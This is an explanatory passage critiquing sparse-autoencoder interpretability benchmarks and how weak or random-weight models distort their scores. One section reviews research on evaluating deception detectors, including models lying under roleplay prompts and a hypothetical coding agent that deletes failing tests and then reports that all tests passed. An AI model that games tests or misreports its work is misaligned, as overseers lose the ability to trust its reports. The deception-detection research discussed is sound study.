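At Llama2-7B's accuracy, the no-edit score is about 0.48. The SAEs that Huang and colleagues trained scored 0.486 on new entities and 0.468 on new prompt templates, so by this measure they did about as well as leaving the model unedited. Swapping the entire activation vector scored about 0.40, because it transfers the language and everything else along with the continent. Their best method, which they trained directly on examples of successful swaps, scored 0.601 and 0.656, respectively.

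Selecting by accuracy can also favor lucky guesses. A model that answers "Europe" for every city will be right about all the European ones, so those cities will rank higher. If the selected cities are mostly European, swapping their continents tests very little. Averaging the ranking over several attributes limits the problem, but continents and genders have so few possible answers that a fixed guess can often be right.

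Reporting the model's accuracy after selection, as Huang and colleagues do, would let a reader work out both ends of the scale. Scores would still depend partly on the model, because it can recall two facts correctly but store them in a way that no tool can separate. In Llama2-7B, all five supervised methods had trouble separating a city's country from its language, and its latitude from its longitude. Layer depth also matters: with the best method, Isolation for the country feature rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. Huang and colleagues regard the entanglement of such facts as a finding about how they are represented in the model, so a low Isolation score doesn't necessarily reflect a flaw in the tool.

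### Removing knowledge from a model that has little

The unlearning evaluation in SAEBench tests whether a researcher can use an SAE to remove dangerous biological knowledge from a model and leave the rest of its knowledge intact. It uses a forget set of biology texts related to the dangerous knowledge and a retain set of ordinary Wikipedia articles.

The researcher measures how often each latent is active on the forget and retain sets, discards those that are active too often on the retain set, and keeps the 10 or 20 remaining latents most often active on the forget set. Whenever one of these is active, the software replaces its value with a negative number, which pushes the activations away from that latent's direction. The model then answers multiple-choice questions from WMDP-bio, a test of hazardous biology knowledge, and from four unrelated subjects in the general-knowledge test MMLU,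 such as US history and geography.

Karvonen and colleagues count only the questions that the unedited model answers correctly under every ordering of the options. A model that always picks A would be right in only six of the 24 orderings of four options, so the question would not count. This rule is stricter than the selection in RAVEL because it sets a minimum for each question. Some guesses can still pass, since a model that always prefers the longest option would be right under every ordering whenever that option is correct.

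By construction, the unedited model scores 100% on the questions that remain. As with the words in the absorption score, a weak model just has fewer of them. Suppose only 20 biology questions survive and the edited model answers half of them correctly. The standard error is then

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) ≈ 0.11

and the 95% interval runs from about 0.28 to 0.72. An SAE that removes most of the knowledge could easily get the same result as one that removes little. With 500 surviving questions, the standard error would be 0.02.

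SAEBench chooses the final score in a way that worsens the error from a small sample. It tries 16 combinations of settings for each SAE, discards those that lower accuracy on the MMLU questions to 0.99 or below, and reports the lowest biology accuracy among the rest. The minimum of several noisy measurements tends to be too low. If all 16 settings left the true accuracy at 0.50 and their errors were independent, the lowest result on 20 questions would average about 0.30. In practice the settings are tested on the same questions, so their errors are correlated and the bias is smaller, but it still makes unlearning look more successful than it was.

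The MMLU requirement also becomes stricter when fewer questions remain. With 1,000 questions, a setting can cause nine errors and still pass, but with 100 or fewer, one error disqualifies it. Using a weak model could therefore rule out an SAE's best settings and make the SAE look worse, even as the small number of biology questions makes it look better.

This problem already affects models much larger than Pythia-160M, which is why SAEBench tests unlearning on Gemma-2-2B with WMDP-bio alone. Karvonen and colleagues suggest using larger models or writing questions better suited to small ones. But a larger model does not guarantee a useful score. In both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, SAEs on the last layer that SAEBench evaluated scored near zero at every dictionary size, so a poor result may also come from editing the model too late in its computation.

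### Steering a weak writer

RAVEL and the unlearning test check for specific answers. Steering asks for a whole text. The researcher adds a direction *w* to the activations at each token while the model writes, in order to bring a concept into its response:

h′ = h + αw

α sets the strength of the push. If the direction represents the Golden Gate Bridge and the prompt requests a bread recipe, the ideal response is a usable recipe that involves the bridge.

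Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared ways of doing this on versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B trained to follow instructions. They used 500 concepts for each of two layers per model and ten instructions per concept. A language model acting as judge gave each response 0, 1 or 2 points for how well it included the concept, how well it related to the instruction, and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

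score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If any of the three scores is zero, the overall score is zero. This prevents a tool from getting a good score by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" endlessly. But it also means that the overall score partly depends on how well the studied model writes. Suppose a strong model gives a fluent and relevant response that only touches on the concept. It gets 1 point for the concept, 2 for following the instruction and 2 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.5. A weak model includes the concept fully but follows the instruction poorly and writes awkwardly, so it gets 2, 1 and 1 points and an overall score of 1.2. The direction gets a lower score on the weak model even though it was better at introducing the concept there.

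Looking only at the concept score doesn't completely solve this. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each concept, chose the one with the best overall score on half of the instructions, and tested it on the other half. For every method, a stronger push made the responses less relevant to the instruction. If a model can barely follow instructions, its responses have little relevance even before the push, so this procedure may choose a weak push, and the concept score will then be low too.

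The table gives the overall scores for four of the methods they tested. Prompting means asking for the concept in words. DiffMean's direction is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. ReFT-r1, their own method, learns a direction from labeled examples by training it both to detect the concept and to make the model write about it.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 |
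|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| DiffMean | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE latent | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |

ReFT-r1 is far behind prompting on the larger model, mostly because prompting works better there than on the smaller model. Prompting relies on the model's ability to follow a request, so it makes sense that it works better on a more capable model. A researcher who tested only the smaller model might conclude that ReFT-r1 is nearly as good as prompting.

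The scores for SAEs hardly changed with the larger model, which is evidence that Gemma-2-2B's weak writing wasn't the main cause of their poor results. But the SAEs differed as well as the models. The concept lists came from SAEs with about 16,000 latents for the smaller model and 131,000 for the larger one, and the SAEs for Gemma-2-2B had been trained on the version without instruction training. Both models are also much more capable than Pythia-160M, so these results can't rule out a floor effect in that model.

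AxBench also measures how well each method detects concepts, and its results show that a method can detect concepts well but steer poorly. Linear probes were among the best detectors. They ranked a text with the concept above one without it about 94% of the time, but their directions scored only 0.098 for steering, averaged over both models. SAE latents were much worse at detection, at about 70%, but slightly better at steering, at 0.165. Using labels to choose the SAE latents raised detection to 92% but did not improve steering.

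Even the detection results may depend on the studied model's capability. GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts that contained a concept, while the studied model wrote the ordinary texts without it. A classifier can exploit differences between the two models' writing, which may be larger when the studied model writes badly. Wu and colleagues reduced this problem by adding harder test texts, also written by GPT-4o-mini, that used related words in a different sense. A classifier that only counted words still reached 91%, which they attribute to statistical biases in generated text. A weak model could therefore make detection easier and steering harder for reasons unrelated to the concept.

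### When the label is about the model's own beliefs

A researcher can look up facts about cities to check a model's answers, but can't look up whether the model is being deceptive. A deception detector is often a probe that classifies the model's activations as honest or deceptive, and testing the probe requires labeled examples of the model's behavior. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers do not yet have the examples they need. The paper mainly concerns strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. Labeling a response as strategic deception therefore requires claims about what the model believes and what it is trying to do.

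One difficulty is telling strategic deception from reflex. A stick insect misleads birds without any intention, and a dog may whine at the door because whining has led to playtime in the garden, without any idea of what its owner believes. One could test this by checking whether the dog keeps whining when its owner is obviously skeptical. Smith and colleagues recommend similar experiments on language models, varying the situation to see whether the behavior depends on what the listener believes. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably executing a learned response. A small model could presumably learn the same response, and a probe that detected it might only be detecting the name.

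Testing a deception detector on a weak model can make the labels wrong as well as lower the score. A model that cannot reason about what a listener believes cannot be strategically deceptive, however misleading its answer is. If the evaluation still labels the answer "strategically deceptive", it counts a detector as wrong for correctly not flagging it. The label "nurse" on a biography doesn't have this problem, because it describes the biography and stays true even if the model has no usable representation of professions.

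Using a more capable model doesn't necessarily fix the labels, because it may recognize that the scenario is fictional. Smith and colleagues give an example from MASK, an honesty benchmark, in which the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely said that everything was secure, while also describing the agent's posture and gaze as though writing a novel. This counts as dishonest under MASK's rules, but the model could equally have been writing a story on request, with no attempt to fool anyone.

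They asked several Google models whether prompts like these were likely to occur in real use. Larger and newer models generally found most of the MASK prompts unconvincing. All the models except Gemma rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than a control set of real prompts. Since the question could lead a model to doubt the prompts, they also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of each prompt's author. It often guessed an AI researcher for the MASK prompts but rarely for the real ones. This is decent evidence that the model can recognize the fiction when asked, though it doesn't prove that the model did so while playing the agent.

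Another test asks a question about viruses, adds that a correct answer will help the user build a bioweapon, and allows only a single letter as the answer. If the model otherwise knows the answer, a wrong letter looks like a deliberate lie. But Gemma 3 27B often gave the wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan, which defeats the purpose of deceiving someone. Smith and colleagues think it may have been trying to follow the instruction and refuse at the same time. They also consider the possibility that Gemma was trying to deceive the user but wasn't capable enough to suppress the disclaimer, and that a larger model would succeed. Because the same prompt might produce different behaviors in different models, they advise checking the responses by hand before reusing an evaluation on a new model.

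A prompt can also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept to this identity under most questioning, but it almost always dropped the roles from MASK when told to stop roleplaying. They conclude that Gemini may have actually believed it was Qwen, in which case its answer was mistaken but honest. They consider this more likely than Gemini simply obeying the system prompt, because telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect.

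An alternative is to label lies, meaning statements that contradict what the model believes. Researchers then don't have to identify a motive, and examples are easier to collect. But they still have to establish the belief, usually by asking the model in another context, and the Qwen example shows that the belief may not carry over. They need a capability check to rule out errors from a model that never knew the right answer, but the check isn't enough, because a model can know the right answer in one context and believe something else in another.

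Researchers could also label a response as deceptive when the model's written reasoning states a plan to deceive. Smith and colleagues consider this reasonable for current models, which have trouble carrying out complex deception without writing out their thoughts. But this method would label any unwritten deception as honest, and a probe trained on such examples might only learn to recognize talk of deceiving. Smith and colleagues see more promise in studying models that act, such as coding agents, because researchers can compare what the model claims with what it does. If an agent deletes the tests that failed and then reports that all tests passed, the deletion gives researchers some evidence beyond its words of what it believed.

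## Did SAEBench show that its metrics fail on a weaker model?

Karvonen and colleagues compare the SAEBench paper's two main models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, in a single paragraph. They report that four label-based metrics behaved differently on the two models, and suggest that this is because Pythia-160M represents the concepts less well. That explanation is only a hypothesis, because they did not report how well Pythia-160M represents the concepts, and the models differ in several other ways that could produce the same result.

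### The comparison

Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs on activations from layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They used seven SAE designs, dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and six sparsity targets ranging from 20 to 640 latents active at once. They trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text, in the same order, so it is fair to compare designs on one model.

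The difference between the models mostly concerns one design, the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. An ordinary SAE only has to rebuild the activations from its full dictionary. A Matryoshka SAE also has to rebuild them from smaller portions of that dictionary. In a version that Chanin trained, the portions contained the first 2,048 latents, the first 8,192 and all 32,768. The training loss added up their errors, along with a term that discourages unused latents:

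‖x − x̂₂₀₄₈‖² + ‖x − x̂₈₁₉₂‖² + ‖x − x̂₃₂₇₆₈‖²

The smallest portion of a Matryoshka SAE's dictionary has too few latents to give every word its own, so it should learn general concepts such as "starts with S", while the later latents add detail. Karvonen and colleagues think this is why Matryoshka SAEs keep general concepts intact in large dictionaries, where other designs tend to fragment them.

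On Gemma-2-2B, with the largest dictionaries and typical sparsity, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight metrics: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. SAEBench reports margins of 30 to 40% on SCR and absorption. Matryoshka SAEs were slightly worse at reconstruction, and they often had no advantage when more than 200 latents were active.

On Pythia-160M, the reconstruction trends were the same as on Gemma-2-2B, but SCR, TPP, sparse probing and absorption showed "substantially different patterns". SAEBench describes only one of these differences in the text, the absence of the Matryoshka advantage on SCR, and presents the rest as plots.

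SCR may have shown no advantage for Matryoshka SAEs on Pythia-160M because they are no better than other designs on that model, in which case the metric worked. Or SCR may be unreliable on both models, and the large advantage on Gemma-2-2B may be the misleading result. Karvonen and colleagues prefer a third explanation, that the metrics depend on concepts that Pythia-160M represents only weakly.

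### How strong are the concepts in a small Pythia model?

The SAEBench software computes several numbers that would help answer this question for Pythia-160M, including the oracle accuracy in SCR and the starting accuracy of each probe in TPP, but the paper doesn't report them. The closest evidence is in the 2024 paper by Karvonen and colleagues, which used Pythia-70M, a model from the same family with less than half as many parameters.

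As described earlier, professions were readable in that model, and SCR's underlying test could distinguish between SAE designs there. In a comparison using the original SHIFT study's setup, the biased probe started at 59% accuracy on professors and nurses. Deleting gender latents raised this to 79% with standard SAEs on the residual stream at layers 3 and 4, and to 88% with 16 standard SAEs spread throughout the model. A single TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of latents active, reached 90%. So this kind of test can give sensible results on a model even smaller than Pythia-160M, at least for an easy pair of professions.

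The 2024 paper left out product categories for Pythia-70M because the probes were poor at them. Product categories make up half of the SCR average in SAEBench, which doesn't mention excluding them for Pythia-160M. If that model's probes were also poor on products, half of the average would be mostly noise, which could hide a real Matryoshka advantage on professions. Separate scores for each pair would show whether this happened.

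The metrics that need labels changed while reconstruction didn't, which is another argument for the weak-concept explanation, since a difference in layer or dictionary size might be expected to affect both. But reconstruction is also by far the steadiest measurement, so it could easily show the same trends on two models when a noisier metric does not, whatever the reason for the change. On four SAEs that Chanin trained for Gemma-2-2B, the differences in reconstruction error between SAEs were about 14 times as large as its fluctuations from one training checkpoint to the next. For SCR, the ratio was below 4 at every setting.

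### What else differs between the two models?

Gemma-2-2B is larger and more capable, but the comparison also changed the following:

| | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at each position | 768 | 2,304 |
| Layer studied | 8 of 12 | 12 of 26 |
| Latents per activation, largest dictionary | 85 | 28 |
| Latents per activation, smallest dictionary | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| Text used to train the model | The Pile | Google's own mixture |
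| Text used to train the SAEs | The Pile | The Pile |

Karvonen and colleagues call both layers "middle layers", but layer 8 is two thirds of the way through Pythia-160M and layer 12 is slightly less than halfway through Gemma-2-2B. Depth can change trends even within one model. In an earlier release of SAEBench, they found that wider dictionaries were always worse at sparse probing in the early layers of Gemma-2-2B, but results in later layers were mixed. A researcher who compared an early layer of one model with a late layer of another could mistake an effect of depth for an effect of capability.

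The largest dictionary has three times as many latents per activation dimension on Pythia-160M as on Gemma-2-2B. This probably doesn't explain why Matryoshka SAEs lack their advantage on Pythia-160M. They gained most over other designs in the largest dictionaries, so a higher ratio should increase their advantage. But the same sparsity level also means something different in each model. With 640 latents active, an SAE on Pythia-160M uses almost as many latents as there are dimensions to reconstruct, while one on Gemma-2-2B uses only about a quarter as many latents as dimensions.

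The SAEs for Pythia-160M were trained on the same dataset as the model itself, while those for Gemma-2-2B were not. An SAE may find a model's concepts more easily in text like the model's own training data, which would favor Pythia-160M. But it's unclear why this would help other designs more than Matryoshka SAEs. A bigger concern is that one of the models may have been trained on more biographies or product reviews than the other, which could affect how well it represents professions and products regardless of its size.

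The absorption test also uses different words for each model, because SAEBench takes them from the model's own vocabulary. That vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens for Pythia-160M and 256,000 for Gemma-2-2B. A larger vocabulary contains more rare words as single tokens, and rare words may be more or less prone to absorption than common ones.

The SCR scores for the two models may also come from different edits, as they did in the 2024 paper, where the researchers removed gender on Pythia-70M and profession on Gemma-2-2B. Even for one SAE, the score can differ a lot between directions. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, a results page on the website that hosts the SAEBench scores, lists SCR in two directions, which presumably correspond to deleting one concept or the other. The SAE scores 0.30 in one direction and 0.12 in the other with two latents deleted, and 0.33 and 0.20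 with five deleted.

The layer and the direction of SCR are the most serious alternatives to the weak-concept explanation, because each can change results on Gemma-2-2B alone.

### A cleaner comparison with Gemma-2-9B

Karvonen and colleagues also tested SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection by Google DeepMind, on Gemma-2-2B and the larger Gemma-2-9B. The SAEs had between 16,000 and a million latents. On both models, larger SAEs had better reconstruction and automated interpretability scores but worse absorption, SCR and TPP scores. Sparse probing scores rose in later layers of both models.

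This comparison has fewer confounds because the models belong to one family, the SAEs share a design, and the layers are at about the same relative depth (5, 12 and 19 of 26 in the smaller model, and 9, 20 and 31 of 42 in the larger one). More than tripling the number of parameters made little difference to the trends.

That fits the idea that the metrics behave consistently once a model represents the concepts well, but it fits the other explanations equally well, because the comparison also held the model family and relative depth fixed. The comparison also can't show whether the Matryoshka advantage persists in a larger model, because all the Gemma Scope SAEs tested used the JumpReLU design, in which each latent has its own activation threshold. The results therefore cover only the effects of dictionary size and layer.

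### Is the Matryoshka advantage larger than the noise?

If the advantage on Gemma-2-2B were a product of chance, its absence on Pythia-160M would need no explanation. Chanin's audit allows a rough check for SCR. If *s* is the standard deviation of its five runs on one SAE, the difference between two SAEs evaluated once each has a standard deviation of about *s*√2. With only five runs to estimate *s*, the 95% threshold for a reliable difference is

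2.776 × s√2 ≈ 3.93s

where 2.776 comes from the *t* distribution with four degrees of freedom. On a Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents, the audit gives the following:

| Metric | Average | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR, 20 latents | 0.263 | 0.008 | 0.03 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.09 |
| TPP, 20 latents | 0.045 | 0.016 | 0.06 |
| RAVEL, final score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
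| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |

A 30% improvement on an SCR of 0.263 would be about 0.08, well above the threshold of 0.03, so the Matryoshka advantage on SCR is too large to come from random seeds in the evaluation. For TPP with 20 latents, the threshold is larger than the score, so even a design that doubled the score might not be detectable in a single run. Chanin did not audit absorption, so there is no comparable figure for the 30 to 40% margin on that metric.

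Retraining an SAE from a different seed can also change its score. Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka variants three times each. For SCR with 20 latents, the training seed accounted for 68% of the variation in scores and the choice of variant for only 15%. SAEBench reports "over 200" SAEs, but its seven designs, three widths, six sparsities and two models make 252 combinations, so few SAEs were probably trained more than once. However, Matryoshka SAEs did well across a range of sparsities, and a lucky training run is unlikely to explain that because each sparsity had its own SAE.

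Small differences are harder to trust. Of the 34 scores that Chanin examined on these variants, only seven clearly reflected the choice of variant, and four of those measured basic properties such as reconstruction error. The other three were the final RAVEL score and two scores from an improved form of sparse probing, which uses 113 datasets instead of five.

### Scores on other model families

Chanin also repeated the evaluations on SAEs for GPT-2 small, which is about the size of Pythia-160M, and for the much larger Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the averages and standard deviations over five runs.

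| Studied model | Latents in the SAE | Sparse probing, 1 latent | SCR, 20 latents | TPP, 20 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 32,000 | 0.700 ± 0.006 | 0.181 ± 0.004 | 0.039 ± 0.001 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16,000 | 0.756 ± 0.004 | 0.363 ± 0.011 | 0.069 ± 0.021 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 65,000 | 0.722 ± 0.009 | 0.263 ± 0.008 | 0.045 ± 0.016 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32,000 | 0.782 ± 0.003 | 0.163 ± 0.005 | 0.026 ± 0.004 |

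Only sparse probing scores roughly follow the models' capability. Llama-3.1-8B has the lowest SCR and TPP scores, below even GPT-2 small. The two Gemma-2-2B SAEs read the same layer but differ by 0.10 on SCR, more than the gap between GPT-2 small and the larger of the two. Because the SAEs come from different projects and layers, the table can't isolate the effect of the model, but it does show that a low SCR score doesn't by itself indicate a weak model.

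The GPT-2 small results are also relevant to the prediction that a faint concept magnifies the noise in SCR. With 20 latents deleted, the setting SAEBench emphasizes, SCR was no noisier on GPT-2 small than on the other models, so there is no sign at that setting that the gap between base and oracle accuracy was too small to use. With 500 deleted, SCR's standard deviation on GPT-2 small rose to 0.060, compared with 0.037 or less on the other models. This evidence comes from only one SAE on one small model, and Chanin did not test any Pythia model.

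### Does a better SAE get a better score?

A large, repeatable advantage can still reflect something other than quality. One of Chanin's tests checks whether a score rises as an SAE trains. The 2024 paper had already run this check over 200 million tokens, and SCR and TPP passed on average. Chanin ran a longer version, over 1.5 billion tokens, with four SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. Two were Matryoshka SAEs and two used BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents across a batch.

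After the first 100 million tokens, SCR with 20 latents fell on both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.070 per billion tokens, but rose by 0.008 on one Matryoshka SAE. With 50 or more latents deleted, SCR fell on the Matryoshka SAEs too. TPP with 20 latents changed little, but with 50 it fell on all four SAEs, by 0.021 to 0.048 per billion tokens.

Chanin considers this a clear sign that the metrics respond to something other than quality, but SCR may be detecting a real flaw in long training. Karvonen and colleagues note in their web post that feature absorption increases with training time, so a BatchTopK dictionary may really become worse at isolating gender in 20 latents even as its reconstruction improves. A Matryoshka dictionary should resist absorption, which would fit the results at 20 latents.

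Chanin's artificial activations provide a more direct test. He paired each SAE's decoder directions one to one with the known features and measured the SAE's quality by the pairs' average cosine similarity. The table shows the correlation between each metric's ranking of 35 trained SAEs and their ranking by quality. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means the reverse order.

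| Metric | Few latents | More latents | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4, 16) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP (10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The sparse probing figures are for tasks based on a single feature that the SAE had room to learn. SCR tracked SAE quality fairly well with 10 latents deleted, and its correlation with quality stayed positive up to 20, the number SAEBench emphasizes. But SCR ranked the perfect dictionary poorly, which suggests that a very high score may not mean a very good SAE. TPP with 10 latents had essentially no relationship to quality, and Chanin recommends against using either SCR or TPP.

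Given these results, some of the four differences on Pythia-160M need more explaining than others. TPP could easily show different patterns on any two models, since it is noisy and poorly related to quality at low settings. Sparse probing is the best supported of the three metrics Chanin tested, but it barely distinguished between SAE designs even on Gemma-2-2B, so there was little pattern to lose on Pythia-160M. The missing Matryoshka advantage on SCR is more informative, because the advantage on Gemma-2-2B was large and SCR has some validity at that setting. The absorption difference may be informative too, but the metric's reliability is still unknown.

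Chanin also varied the artificial activations, which is the closest the audit comes to changing the studied model. SCR's correlation with quality was 0.90 when the strength of active features varied more, 0.30 when features were active half as often, and −0.10 when they were active one and a half times as often. Each figure comes from five trained SAEs, and swapping two neighbors in a ranking of five lowers a perfect correlation to 0.90, so the exact values mean little. Still, they suggest that SCR's validity can depend on how often a model's features are active and how much their strength varies. Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B could differ in these ways even if they represented professions equally well.

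### An experiment that could separate the causes

A better comparison would use one family of models trained on the same text, such as Pythia, whose models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were all trained on the same data in the same order. Researchers could train Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs on four sizes between 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters, at the same relative depth and with the same number of latents per activation. They would also need to scale the number of active latents to the size of the activations, and train each SAE from several seeds.

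To test whether weak concepts explain the result, researchers would measure how well a full-activation probe recognizes each profession and product category in every model, then calculate the Matryoshka advantage separately for each pair. They would also fix the direction of SCR in advance. If weak concepts are the explanation, the advantage should grow with probe accuracy. Within Pythia-160M, it should also appear on the pairs that the model represents well, such as professors and nurses, and disappear on those it represents badly. If it is missing on all pairs, weak concepts are probably not the main cause.

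Larger models still differ from smaller ones in the number of layers and activations. Pythia's saved training checkpoints avoid this problem, because an early and a late checkpoint of one model have the same architecture but different capabilities. If Matryoshka SAEs gained an advantage on SCR only after the model had learned to represent the relevant professions, Karvonen and colleagues' explanation would be much more convincing. Varying the layer and dictionary size on a single checkpoint would show how much of the original difference those choices could have produced.

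The experiment could start by running the profession and product probes on Pythia-160M at layer 8 and splitting the model's SCR scores by pair. This would test the weak-concept explanation without training new SAEs.

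## What do the metrics report for a model that has learned nothing?

A low score from Pythia-160M is hard to interpret because nobody knows how well that model represents professions. A model with random weights removes this uncertainty, since it hasn't learned any concepts. A metric that measures learned concepts should fall to its floor on such a model. If the metric stays high, a high score on a weak model can't show that it has learned anything.

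### Automated interpretability with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran this test on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025, published at ICLR 2026). They compared five versions of each model, which differ in their layer weights and in their embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up for each token before the first layer.

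| Version | Embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Step 0 | Random, as they were before training | Random, as they were before training |
| Re-randomized with embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained ones | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained ones |
| Re-randomized without embeddings | Trained | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained ones |
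| Control | New random noise each time a token occurs | Trained |

In the first four versions, "nurse" always starts from the same vector. In the control it starts from a different one each time, so no information about the words reaches the layers.

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on each version and sampled 100 latents per SAE. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 wrote a description of each latent, then acted as judge in a test called fuzzing. The judge is given texts with some tokens marked and uses the description to decide whether the latent is active on those tokens. The score is the probability that the judge ranks a correctly marked text above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

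The control scored close to 0.5, but the random versions scored much closer to the trained model than to the control. Reconstruction metrics such as explained variance showed the same pattern. A sample of 100 latents is too small to detect slight differences between versions, but large enough to show that the scores didn't fall sharply. The results were similar in the models where Heap and colleagues trained the SAEs on ten times as much text.

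The gap in scores between trained and random versions was wider in small models such as Pythia-70M than in Pythia-6.9B. One would expect the opposite, because the larger model learns more during training. Heap and colleagues suspect that scores rise with model size because larger models get larger dictionaries, whose latents can be more specific. They used 64 latents per activation dimension, or about 33,000 for Pythia-70M and 262,000 for Pythia-6.9B. The vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so only the larger dictionary could have a separate latent for each token. A latent that responds to a single token is easy to describe, even in a random network.

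However, the interpretability scores stayed similar when they trained SAEs on Pythia-1B with only about 4,000 latents, or two per activation dimension. These SAEs also had fewer latents active at once (four instead of 32), so the check doesn't isolate the effect of dictionary size, but it makes size unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Token entropy

Latents from the random versions are mostly simple. In one re-randomized version of Pythia-6.9B, a latent in layer 20 is active on "Stark" in Starkville, the company Stark Raving Solutions, and Tony Stark. These names share a token but no meaning, yet the describing model wrote that the latent represents "individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something".

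To measure this simplicity, Heap and colleagues took the texts on which a latent is most active and calculated how its activity is spread over different tokens. If *p_t* is the share of the activity that falls on token *t*, the entropy is:

H = −Σ p_t log p_t

The entropy is zero if all the activity falls on one token and grows as the activity spreads over more tokens. In the trained models, average entropy increased from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random models, it was usually lower and didn't increase in later layers.

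High entropy doesn't make a latent abstract, because a latent that responds to tokens at random also has high entropy. The fuzzing score helps to distinguish the two cases. These examples are from Pythia-6.9B, and the entropy values appear to be on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Latent | Entropy | Fuzzing score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, layer 4: the word "black" | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| Trained, layer 20: parts of surnames, such as Dunham and Jolie | 0.64 | 0.90 |
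| Control, layer 4: no clear pattern | 0.61 | 0.57 |

In the random versions, fuzzing scores tended to fall as entropy rose. The trained model also had latents, such as the one for surnames, that responded to many tokens but still fit their descriptions. These latents are the best evidence of learning in this experiment, but an average over all latents hides them because single-token latents score just as well.

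This makes automated interpretability a weaker fallback for a researcher who distrusts sparse probing on Pythia-160M, because a good automated interpretability score could come entirely from latents for individual words.

### The same test with SAEBench metrics

Karvonen and colleagues tried several of their own metrics on Pythia-1B. They trained SAEs with 16,000 latents, each on 100 million tokens, on layer 10 of the finished model and of the untrained model (step 0). The SAEs on the finished model scored clearly higher on sparse probing and SCR, and slightly higher on automated interpretability.

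They suggest that they found a difference in interpretability partly because they used another test, detection, in which the judge predicts which texts activate the latent without seeing any marks. But Heap and colleagues also ran a detection test, and again found similar results for trained and random models. The two papers disagree only a little, since a slight advantage for trained models doesn't mean that scores collapse for random ones.

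For reconstruction, Karvonen and colleagues needed a substitute for the usual measure of how much worse the model predicts text, because a random model predicts text badly whatever happens to its activations. They measured how far the model's predictions move from the original ones, using the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. D_SAE is the divergence when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations, and D_zero is the divergence when zeros replace them:

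score = (D_zero − D_SAE) / D_zero

The finished model scored higher even though its predictions moved further. With invented numbers, the finished model might have a D_zero of 6.0 and a D_SAE of 0.3, which gives a score of 0.95. A random model might have a D_zero of only 0.10 and a D_SAE of 0.03, which gives a score of 0.70. The random model's activations have little effect on its predictions, so a good reconstruction has less to preserve.

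The full-activation probe was 94% accurate on the finished model and 84% on the random one. If guessing gives 50%, the probe on the random model, which has learned nothing, gains 34 of the 44 percentage points between guessing and the finished model's score. The 84% would mean little if most test texts lacked the label, since a classifier that always answered "no" would then do well. SAEBench only requires that at least a fifth of the texts have the label, and with exactly a fifth, that classifier would score 80%. But the test sets must be closer to balanced than that, because single entries of the residual stream averaged just 65% on Gemma-2-2B.

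### How a random network can reach 84%

A random network can't know what a nurse is, but it preserves the identity of words. Suppose that each word *w* produces roughly the same vector *v_w* at layer 10 wherever it appears. The probe receives the average over a text of *n* tokens, which is then approximately

x̄ = (1/n) Σ c_w v_w

where *c_w* is the number of times the word occurs. A linear probe with weights *P* computes

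P · x̄ = (1/n) Σ c_w (P · v_w)

This is a word-count classifier in which each word w has the weight P · v_w. Biographies containing the words "patient" and "surgery" can get a high nurse score even if the network's weights are random.

Pythia-1B's 2,048 activations can represent 50,000 tokens with little overlap, because random vectors with 2,048 entries are almost at right angles to one another, with cosine similarities of around 1/√2048 ≈ 0.022. Take a text of 128 different tokens, each with a vector of length 1, and a probe that points along the vector for "dental". One occurrence of "dental" adds 1 to the probe's output summed over the text. The other 127 tokens add random noise with a standard deviation of about √127 × 0.022 ≈ 0.25. A single occurrence therefore adds about four times the noise's standard deviation, and a probe can combine many such words.

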